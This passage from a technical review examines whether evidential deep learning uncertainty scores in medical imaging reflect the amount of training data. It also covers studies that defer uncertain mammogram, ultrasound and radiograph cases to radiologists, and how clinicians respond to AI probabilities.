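This is lowest at S = 2p(1 − p)/λ. For an evenly split group and λ = 0.001, S is 500, or about 250 units of evidence for each answer, as in the earlier table for ambiguous radiographs. The formula is accurate only for small λ, but the exact solution doesn't depend on the number of images either.

The table compares this with simple counting, in which every image adds one unit of evidence.

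| Images in the group, 70% with the finding | u from counting | u from training, λ = 0.01 | u from training, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The number of images cancels because the loss applies the penalty to every image. Each extra image adds one fit term and one penalty, so the balance between them does not change. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the prior counts once for the whole dataset, so new data gradually outweigh it.

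If every image in the group has the same label, however, the original loss keeps falling as evidence for the correct class grows, because the network can avoid any penalty by producing no evidence for the wrong class. The loss therefore pushes u towards zero whether the group has five images or 5,000.

### What has been proved

Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a loss that trains a network to represent its uncertainty faithfully. The uncertainty should fall, on average, as the number of observations grows, and with unlimited data it should vanish, with all belief placed on the true probability. They studied the simplest case, repeated tosses of a coin, which is equivalent to the group of identical images above. They allowed the network to output any distribution over the coin's bias, not just a Dirichlet.

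The first theorem shows that under losses without a penalty, including the squared error and the log loss, the best report is always complete certainty, even after a few tosses. Two further theorems show that the method still fails with a penalty if λ is above one threshold or below another.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the proofs of those two theorems contain an error. Both proofs take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem about small λ fails, but the conclusion about large λ holds for every λ above zero, so the method still violates the second requirement.

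Bengs and colleagues' own simulation also shows behaviour that, by their argument, the loss should not produce. With λ = 1, the uncertainty of the best report fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, on a scale where a flat distribution scores about 10 and certainty scores zero. For λ of 0.1 and above, the results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 8.19. This would be expected if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, as in Bayesian statistics, rather than once per toss, as in their formula. If so, the table mainly shows how applying the penalty once might fix the problem.

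Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what the network should learn when the loss is the averaged log loss (the digamma version) and the penalty covers all the evidence. The ideal alphas are

α_k = 1 + η_k/λ

where η_k is the true probability of class k. The total evidence is always 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a group of images with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gets evidence of (7, 3), and with λ = 0.01 it gets (70, 30). With λ = 1, a perfectly clear image gets just one unit, which explains the low ideal probability worked out earlier for the ultrasound network.

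The theorem of Shen and colleagues also covers the squared error, where the network's target is again fixed but has no such simple formula. It does not strictly cover the original 2018 method, because they analyse a penalty on all the evidence. The original penalty gives the same result for images with mixed labels, but not for images whose labels all agree.

If λ were 1/n for a group of n images, the evidence would equal the true count, n. But a training set might contain 5,000 normal chest images and 12 of a rare disease, and no single λ would give the true count for both. Bengs and colleagues considered letting λ shrink as the data grow, but objected that someone outside the network would then be setting its uncertainty.

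*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) defines a reference distribution to compare the network with. This is the distribution of predictions we would get for one image if we collected many fresh training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary classifier on each. Its spread is a reasonable standard for epistemic uncertainty because it shows how much the prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the data.

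They proved that, for any source of data, there is some λ and some input for which the evidential answer differs from the reference. This result is weak on its own, because a developer might not choose that λ. It is stronger when combined with Shen and colleagues' formula, because the reference narrows as the training set grows and the evidential target does not. A given λ can therefore match the reference for at most one training set size.

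Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training images. They also analysed losses that average the class probabilities before comparing them with the label. Any amount of evidence gives the same loss if the average probabilities are the same, and repeated training runs on the same data ended with very different amounts.

In a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and colleagues asked whether a better loss could fix the problem. A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest, on average, when a forecaster reports the true probability. They argued that virtually no such rule exists for distributions over probabilities. Shen and colleagues reply that this result concerns losses that score a distribution against individual labels, so it does not rule out training a network to match a spread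 that other networks have already produced, as their own repair does.

### Whether trained networks behave this way

These proofs describe the best possible solution. In practice, training stops early and the network treats similar images alike, so the number of images could still affect u.

Shen and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs. They trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measured accuracy and average epistemic uncertainty on held-out images. With more training data, accuracy rose as expected, but average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on how ambiguous the images are, changed with λ. Their experiments focused on four later variants of the method, so they are less direct evidence about the 2018 version that most medical studies started from.

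Jürgens and colleagues used simulated data so that they could draw as many training sets as they needed. The input was a single number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label varied from 0.5 to 0.9. As a reference, they trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples, and they compared these with evidential networks at 100, 500 and 1,000 training points. Without a penalty, the evidential network reported almost no uncertainty about its probabilities at every sample size, and its evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With λ = 0.01 the uncertainty was wider but still far from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. This mismatch changed little as λ varied from 0 to 0.5.

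The loss constrains the network's output only on images like those in the training set. On unfamiliar scans, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, unless the developers add unusual images to the training data.

### A test called epistemic calibration

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a way to check such uncertainties against data. Many models give a distribution over the probability of a finding. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases given the same distribution, the share of positives equals the distribution's mean. Equivalently, the average squared difference between this share and probabilities drawn from the distribution equals the distribution's variance.

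Suppose a model gives 200 images a mean probability of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. If 160 of the images are positive, the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequency is also 0.01, and the error is zero. If only 120 are positive, the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the error is the 0.04 by which it exceeds the variance. The proposed measure, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), groups cases with similar predictions and averages these errors.

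Hoarau tested Bayesian models, ensembles, random forests and two methods that randomly switch off parts of the network, including Monte Carlo dropout. On photographs, the two switching-off methods scored between 0.00 and 0.01, and random forests scored about 0.04. Hoarau did not test evidential neural networks, and cites Jürgens and colleagues' view that these networks are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty. An older evidential method based on nearest neighbours scored 0.08 to 0.09, but Hoarau included it only as an illustration and had to convert its output into a form the method was not designed for.

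An evidential network as badly calibrated as the one in Baur and colleagues' chest X-ray benchmark would have a high EECE. The average of the squared calibration gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so an ordinary calibration error of 0.4 implies an EECE of at least 0.16.

Hoarau's measure can't settle the argument about the amount of evidence, though. In the example, the variance of 0.01 appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only the squared gap between 0.8 and the true frequency. A network that multiplied all its alphas by 100 would keep the same means and the same error. The measure can detect whether images with the same stated probability turn out differently when their uncertainty differs, which is narrower but still useful.

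### The case for using u anyway

Referring doubtful cases to a radiologist only requires u to rank cases sensibly. Jürgens and colleagues make this point, and think it probably explains why evidential methods do well at detecting out-of-distribution images. Shen and colleagues take a similar view, comparing evidential networks with energy-based detectors, which are trained to produce large total outputs on familiar images and small ones on unfamiliar images. On this reading, u is a detector's score, and its value means little except relative to the scores of other images.

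The choice of λ then affects what the score detects. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and smaller values always improved the detection of unfamiliar images. But a small λ keeps u low on ambiguous images, so a developer who tunes λ to detect unfamiliar images may lose the ability to detect images of borderline hearts.

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, who invented the method, still defend the stronger reading. In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), they write that the variance will be very small when an image closely resembles many training images. As evidence, they show that ten more passes through the training data with the evidential loss can convert an existing softmax classifier into an evidential one. On CIFAR10, this lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 94.8%. Their confidence score fell from 0.78 to 0.38 for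 misclassified images and from 0.76 to 0.43 for unfamiliar images, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for correctly classified ones.

These improvements are large and are the ones a hospital would want. However, they do not test the claim about resemblance, because the comparison is between kinds of image, not between large and small training sets. The score is also based on the class probabilities rather than on u. In a further test, Sensoy and colleagues joined two classifiers into one and found that uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.32 before the conversion. An AUROC of 0.32 is worse than guessing, so that baseline was unusually weak.

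### Repairs

*Density-based methods* calculate the evidence for a class by multiplying the number of training images in that class by an estimate of how densely they cluster around the new image. An unfamiliar image lies where the density is low, so it gets little evidence and a high u, which is close to what people expect u to mean.

Density is hard to estimate because neural networks describe images with long lists of numbers, and density estimates become unreliable as the lists get longer. Shen and colleagues compared two density-based methods, PostNet and NatPN, with a plain evidential network on photographs. They found no clear advantage for the density-based methods and reported trouble even with lists of moderate length. They also found that methods trained on examples of unusual images depended heavily on the choice of network.

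*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more general one, a mixture of Dirichlet distributions. The network also outputs a quantity τ and a set of class weights, and each distribution in the mixture gives τ extra units to one class.

For a liver scan that could be S3 or S4, alphas of (1, 1, 11, 11) describe a firm belief in an even split. A mixture with alphas of 1, τ = 20 and weights of one half each on S3 and S4 describes a belief that the scan is clearly one or clearly the other. Both give S3 and S4 a probability of 0.46 each, but their epistemic uncertainty, measured as the total variance of the class probabilities, is 0.02 for the first and 0.36 for the second. A standard evidential network cannot express the second belief.

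Yoon and Kim trained a network on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then showed it pictures of clothing. The standard method gave the ambiguous digits and the clothing similar uncertainty, and it gave some clear digits high uncertainty. Their method ranked the groups correctly, with clear digits lowest and clothing highest. Yoon and Kim also report that it outperforms existing methods on noisy data and on data with rare classes, and that its uncertainty falls as training data increase.

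That last finding is encouraging, but the loss does not guarantee it. The loss still contains the variance, so it falls as the alphas grow, and it has no direct penalty on the evidence. Yoon and Kim rely on spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change from one image to the next. In effect, this limit serves the same purpose as λ.

*Changing the starting amounts.* *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that networks produce more evidence for classes with many training examples. In a breast cancer dataset, the network often produced strong evidence for other subtypes when shown Her2 cases, so it misclassified them confidently. It produced little evidence for the Her2 cases it classified correctly.

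Class size evidently does affect evidence in real networks, contrary to the idealised theory, but this is unhelpful because a low u can mean that a case resembles a common class, whether or not the answer is right. To correct this, Chen and colleagues give each class a starting amount that depends on how often the network classifies it correctly. A class it gets right half the time starts with twice as much as one it always gets right. They also add a term to the loss that evens out the average evidence between classes. They report higher accuracy and more reliable uncertainty on five datasets. If the method works as intended, though, rare and common diseases end up with similar evidence, which makes u even less of a count.

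Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the training images, and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread provides information that single labels lack. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the method was among the best for detecting unfamiliar images and for ranking errors, with the clearest lead on CIFAR100. Its epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training data grew. A hospital would need only one pass per image, but the developer would have to train 101 networks.

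The published evidence for these repairs comes mainly from photographs and images of digits. Chen and colleagues' cancer example classifies tumour subtypes, not findings on a scan. The results may not carry over to radiographs, partly because two chest images can be almost identical apart from a small nodule. An image may therefore lie in a region dense with training images and still show a finding absent from them.

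### Reading u in a clinic

A value of u = 0.7 beside a scan may mean that the model has seen few similar cases. But after training with the full penalty, a common borderline appearance gives the same value, as with breasts between two density categories. A radiologist can't tell from u alone which explanation applies.

Misreading a low u is more dangerous than misreading a high one. Suppose a rare tumour appears in five training scans, all with the same wrong label. The original loss pushes the model towards strong evidence and a u near zero, just as it would for thousands of correctly labelled scans, so a low u would not justify trusting the model on this kind of case.

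The COVID-19 experiment by Khosravi and colleagues is consistent with these mixed results, since u was only slightly lower on normal chest images like those in the training data than on kinds of image absent from that data.

A developer could test whether u reflects the amount of relevant training data in a particular product by retraining the network on, say, 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and comparing the average u on the same held-out scans. If accuracy improves while u stays flat, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, u does not measure this. The software could instead search the training set for images similar to a scan and show the radiologist how many there are and how doctors labelled them.

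## Passing uncertain cases to a radiologist: studies on existing records

Withholding a prediction helps a patient only if someone else then reads the image better than the classifier would have. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and on 95% of the 750 it is most confident about. Those 750 cases account for about 712 of its correct answers. The other 188 or so come from the remaining 250 cases, so it is right on about 75% of those. If it withholds them, a radiologist must be right on more than 75% of them for overall accuracy to improve.

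Radiologists who are right on 80% of the withheld cases supply 200 correct answers, and the total rises to 912.5, or 91.25%. Radiologists who are right on 70% supply only 175, and the total falls to 88.75%, which is worse than the classifier alone. In general,

change in accuracy = share withheld × (radiologists' accuracy on withheld cases − classifier's accuracy on them)

A risk-coverage curve cannot distinguish these two outcomes because it includes only the cases the classifier answers. The radiologists' overall accuracy isn't enough to distinguish them either, because images that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. A radiologist who is right on 90% of all cases might be right on only 70% of the withheld ones.

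Withholding more cases can also undo a gain in accuracy. Suppose the hospital lowers its cut-off and withholds another 150 cases, on which the classifier is right 90% of the time and the radiologists 85%. The radiologists would get an average of 127.5 of these cases right, compared with 135 for the classifier, and overall accuracy would fall from 91.25% to 90.5%.

### When referring more cases makes the result worse

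*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) measured this effect on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The data cover 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries, with the correct diagnosis taken from tissue analysis. Sixty-six doctors read the examinations, about 14 for each one, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if the classifier had passed any given case to a doctor.

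They plotted the joint error against coverage, τ:

joint error(τ) = classifier's errors on the cases it keeps + doctors' errors on the rest

Both terms are shares of all the patients. At τ = 1 the curve gives the classifier's error rate, and at τ = 0 it gives the doctors'. If the uncertainty score is useful, the curve falls below both rates at some τ in between, and referring more cases than at its lowest point raises the joint error.

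On images from ultrasound machines absent from the training data, the classifier and doctors together achieved an F1 score about 4% higher than either alone, with doctors reading only a quarter of the cases. On images from unfamiliar hospitals and machines, the classifier alone no longer outperformed the doctors, and the best results required referring more cases.

The best share of cases to refer is hard to determine, however. On patients from familiar centres, one of the seven uncertainty methods did best at 60% coverage and another, temperature scaling, at 95%. Konuk and colleagues consider temperature scaling the best support for doctors in this setting, but averaged over coverage from 50% to 100%, it had the same joint F1 as the plain network, 0.79. The test set had 278 patients, so 95% coverage means referring about 14 of them. The group also used the test results to choose the best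 uncertainty measure for each network, so all the peaks are somewhat optimistic.

In a second arrangement, a less experienced doctor and the classifier both assess every patient, and an expert decides if they disagree or the classifier abstains. This made the results depend less on the method and the coverage, but required more of the doctors' time.

### Hybrid reading of Dutch screening mammograms

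Verboom and colleagues (2025) simulated handing cases over to radiologists on a much larger scale in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology*. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The study used records of 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. RSNA, the journal's publisher, reports in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that screening had found 332 cancers and another 34 had appeared between screening rounds.

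The software gives each examination a cancer probability score and a separate uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is above a cut-off, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise, the software decides alone and recalls the woman for further tests if the cancer score is above a second cut-off.

Verboom and colleagues divided the women into two equal groups and used the first to set both cut-offs. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, they looked for the pair that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without detecting fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. They then applied those cut-offs unchanged to the second group. This is a fairer test than the one used by Tardy and colleagues, who picked the best cut-offs on the test images.

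| Reading method, second group | Examinations read by radiologists | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Hybrid reading | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |

The difference in detection is about two cancers in about 20,700 examinations. If the software had read alone, set to find about as many cancers as double reading, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000.

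The split worked because it met the condition in the formula. On the uncertain examinations, the software found fewer cancers than the radiologists at the same specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). On the certain ones, its sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, a difference of about three cancers. The software's AUROC was 0.96 on certain examinations and 0.87 on uncertain ones. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that the radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations.

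Entropy was the best of the eight uncertainty measures the group tried. They calculated it from the average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region. With two possible answers, entropy depends only on that probability, so any ordinary classifier could be used to calculate it. Entropy is highest at 0.5 and equally low at 0.1 and 0.9, so a cut-off passes the cases in a band around 0.5 to a radiologist.

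A simpler rule sent the examinations with the highest cancer scores to radiologists, who had to read 91.1% of all examinations to match double reading. Part of the hybrid strategy's advantage over this rule may come from letting the software decide at both ends of the scale, whereas the simpler rule never let it recall anyone. Sending radiologists the examinations in a middle band of cancer scores would have been a closer comparison.

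The hybrid strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found and that the software was confident about. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography* describes the case, a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One radiologist had seen nothing to report and the other a suspicious finding, and a further reading had led to her recall. Her uncertainty score was 0.57. The software alone would also have missed cancers in two other women, but their scores of 0.86 and 0.98 were high enough for their cases to go to the radiologists.

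The study did not measure reading time, so the 38.1% saving is in examinations, not hours. If an uncertain examination took 20% longer to read than a certain one, the time saving would be about 34%. Radiologists might read differently if they saw only the harder cases, although cancer was about as common in uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as in certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in countries such as the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The group plans a prospective study.

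### CoDoC: learning when to defer

The Dutch rule withholds the cases on which the software is uncertain, whether or not radiologists do better on them. Google's CoDoC system, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an earlier attempt to learn from past cases whether radiologists do better on such cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary version of the paper, describes the system in detail. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic system and doesn't change it. For each past case it needs the existing system's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.

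CoDoC uses these to estimate, for each score, whether the clinicians or the system did better. Suppose 2% of all cancers and 1% of all healthy women have scores just below the system's threshold for recall, so the system clears all of them. If clinicians would find 60% of those cancers and wrongly recall 10% of those healthy women, deferring to them raises sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.1 points. The lowest scores might include 0.1% of all cancers and half of all healthy women. Deferring there would raise sensitivity by at most 0.1 points and, if clinicians wrongly recalled 5% of those healthy women, lower specificity by 2.5 points. A setting called λ determines how much a point of sensitivity is worth in specificity, and CoDoC defers wherever the gain outweighs the loss.

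Cancers are rare, so few past cases share any given score, and CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing worked better than simply searching for the best cut-offs when the dataset was small, but made almost no difference when it was large.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, double reading, set for sensitivity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 |
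| UK mammograms, double reading, set for specificity | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, single reading | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis radiographs, third manufacturer | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

(Each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent.)

The result in the second row is the most impressive, because CoDoC did slightly better than double reading on both measures while cutting readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the reduction calculated from the rounded specificities is about a fifth.

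The result in the first row is less clear-cut. Among the 25,856 women in the test, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but wrongly recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior", but they allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. Double reading wrongly recalled only 3.9% of healthy women, so a system could have more than doubled that rate and still passed. The US result is based on about 30 cancers.

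The tuberculosis test used radiographs of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and software from five manufacturers. CoDoC raised specificity for three of the five products but brought no significant gain for the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test cases themselves and defer in up to ten ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the software alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a handover system.

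All of this was a simulation on past records. It assumed that the clinicians read each image without seeing the software's opinion.

### Deferral after CoDoC

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, applied the same kind of calculation to liver fibrosis on CT scans. The system deferred 36 of the 192 test patients at their own hospital to radiologists, and for 23 of these the final stage matched the tissue result or moved closer to it. The overall gain was small. The combined system scored 0.92 on the Obuchowski index, a version of AUROC for ordered stages, compared with 0.90 for the network and 0.91 for the radiologists' reports. At a second hospital it scored 0.87, the same as the reports.

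Learned deferral did worse on chest radiographs read by real radiologists. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 images that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI was right on 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone on 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance on 92.3%. A system that learned to choose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

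Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system was given a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. But a version that received only the name of the finding, with no information about the image or the AI's output, did equally well. The gain therefore came from learning who is best at each finding and did not require recognising uncertain patients. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers for each image, which probably makes the human reader look more accurate than a single radiologist on duty would be.

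In an earlier study, *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) report that adding uncertainty to learned deferral cut the share of patients deferred for pleural effusion from 69% to 36%, with the F1 score unchanged at 0.96.

None of these workflows used an evidential score. Konuk and colleagues' seven methods did not include evidential learning, and CoDoC and the liver system used ordinary confidence scores. Ghesu and colleagues withheld predictions in their chest radiograph experiments but did not pass the withheld cases to a radiologist. Their radiologists also supplied the test labels, so the results do not independently measure how often a radiologist would be right on a withheld case.

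An evidential classifier would fit into a system like CoDoC, but the system would need both the uncertainty u and the class probability. CoDoC uses the same score to decide whether to defer and to determine the software's answer, and u can be low whether that answer is positive or negative. Estimating the clinicians' advantage for every combination of u and class probability would take many more cases with confirmed diagnoses.

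### Choosing a cut-off

These studies set their cut-offs in different ways. The Dutch group minimised the radiologists' workload while keeping detection and recall at the programme's existing rates. CoDoC's cut-offs depend on λ, a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* (2024) set its uncertainty cut-offs for lung nodules at the 90th and 95th percentiles in data from a Danish screening trial. A percentile fixes the workload, since 10% or 5% of similar nodules will exceed it, but it does not limit the errors among the rest.

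The developer usually has the data needed to draw the curves, but the choice of a point on them affects missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies and waiting times, and the hospital or screening programme has to answer for these. It therefore seems reasonable for the developer to supply the curves and for the clinicians in charge to choose the point. Konuk and colleagues suggest that administrators use joint curves to match the number of referrals to the number of doctors available.

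A hospital also needs local cases to check the choice. At the Dutch detection rate, 1,000 screening examinations contain about seven detectable cancers, so one more or one fewer missed cancer is weak evidence. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC adapted to a new American site with as few as 40 local cases, but confirming that it still finds enough cancers would take thousands of cases.

### Keeping the cut-off valid

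A hospital's cut-off can become wrong even if no one changes it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammogram software on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites, which did not affect patients' care. The software had done well on 115,973 older mammograms from five screening services, but the images in live use differed enough that the cut-off needed recalibrating.

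Differences between machines are one likely cause. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the British screening programme, and found many different processing versions, settings and radiation doses. Software versions also changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies test one algorithm at one site with one type of machine, as the Dutch study did. Manufacturers also regularly update their approved AI products, and a new version may score the same image differently, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

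A cut-off can be less safe where the disease is more common, even if the images look the same. Suppose the software confidently clears 60% of healthy women and, by mistake, 5% of those with cancer. In a screening programme with 9 cancers per 1,000 women, about 0.8 of every 1,000 women it clears have cancer. In a clinic with 30 cancers per 1,000, the figure is about 2.6, roughly three times as high.

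Radiologists' accuracy also varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the example at the start of this section, a fall in accuracy on the withheld cases from 80% to 74% would be enough to turn the gain into a loss. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the radiologist was right on recently deferred cases and defers less when accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learned deferral on chest radiographs, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy drifted over a working week. But a hospital often learns whether a reading was right only after a biopsy or months of follow-up, which is far too late to detect a drop in accuracy caused by fatigue that morning.

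The share of cases the software withholds is much easier to monitor, because it requires no diagnoses. If it rose from 62% to 75% in the week after a software update, the hospital would know to investigate. A steady share is weaker evidence that the software is still working properly, since it could be withholding as many cases as before, but the wrong ones.

### Which patients' cases are withheld

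An average gain can hide a loss for a smaller group of patients. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the opening example come from 800 patients in a large group and 200 in a small one, and the classifier is right on 92% of cases in the large group and 82% in the small one.

| | Large group (800) | Small group (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, all cases | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Cases withheld | 150 | 100 | 250 |
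| Classifier on the cases it keeps | 97% | 82% | 95% |
| With radiologists right on 80% of withheld cases | 93.8% | 81% | 91.25% |

Here the classifier's uncertainty identifies its mistakes in the large group but not in the small one. Half of the small group's cases go to a radiologist, compared with fewer than a fifth of the large group's, and the small group ends up slightly worse off.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports this kind of widening gap in experiments that included chest radiographs with pleural effusion. Withholding uncertain cases raised average accuracy but often helped most in the groups where accuracy was already high. The risk is greatest when a network relies on a misleading shortcut. For example, if it associates chest drains with fluid, it may be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid and no drain. When networks were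 trained to be about equally accurate for every group, withholding cases improved accuracy in all of them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with few training examples, so their cases are also more likely to be withheld.

A higher rate of withheld cases does not always disadvantage a group of patients. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more often among the uncertain cases, but two radiologists would still have read their mammograms, as happens for every woman now. CoDoC deferred more women over 70 in the British data without being given their ages, because its diagnostic software was much less specific than the radiologists for that group. Deferring recovered most of the lost specificity, though the combined system still did not beat the radiologist for these women. But if withheld cases had to wait two weeks for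 a reading while others got an answer the same day, older women would face longer delays. A hospital would therefore need to compare groups by final accuracy and waiting time as well as by how often the software withholds their cases.

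## Clinicians shown an uncertainty value, and what regulators ask for

The deferral studies assumed that a radiologist reads each withheld case without seeing the software's answer. Many products instead show the answer, often with a probability or score, and the radiologist decides how much weight to give it. Experiments with real readers suggest that this is difficult, especially when the software's answer is uncertain.

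### Chest radiographs with the AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest radiographs from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's probability for each finding, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference answer came from the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

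Each radiologist worked under several conditions, so differences in skill could not distort the comparison. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists read images from the same 60 patients four times, once per condition, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the earlier readings.

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined its probabilities with a typical radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI than without it, even though their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took 4% longer per case with the AI. The clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average error by 4%.

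The average effect was flat, but the AI's probabilities helped when the AI was nearly sure that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a reader updates an opinion:

log odds with AI = d × (log odds from the reader's own reading) + b × (strength of the AI's evidence, in log odds)

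An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was smaller than d) and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

For example, suppose a shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of a finding at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Taken alone, the AI's output would multiply the odds by 4. But the AI's output is based on the same shadow, so it should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.25, which makes the correct odds 5 to 1, or 0.83. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it half weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2 and gets 8 to 1, or 0.89, which is too high even though the radiologist underweighted the AI.

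Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists keep making these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. That partly supports the design by Ghesu and colleagues, in which the software shows no probability when it is uncertain. In the radiologist experiment, however, "uncertain" means a probability far from both 0 and 1. Software with a cut-off on u would still show the probability for cases like the enlarged heart described earlier, and its value of 0.5 is the kind that did harm in the experiment.

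### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

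| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are large, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that the readers were responding to a simulated product. The product's first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust it. It was then wrong 30% of the time, and a radiologist who noticed that in daily work might well stop using it.

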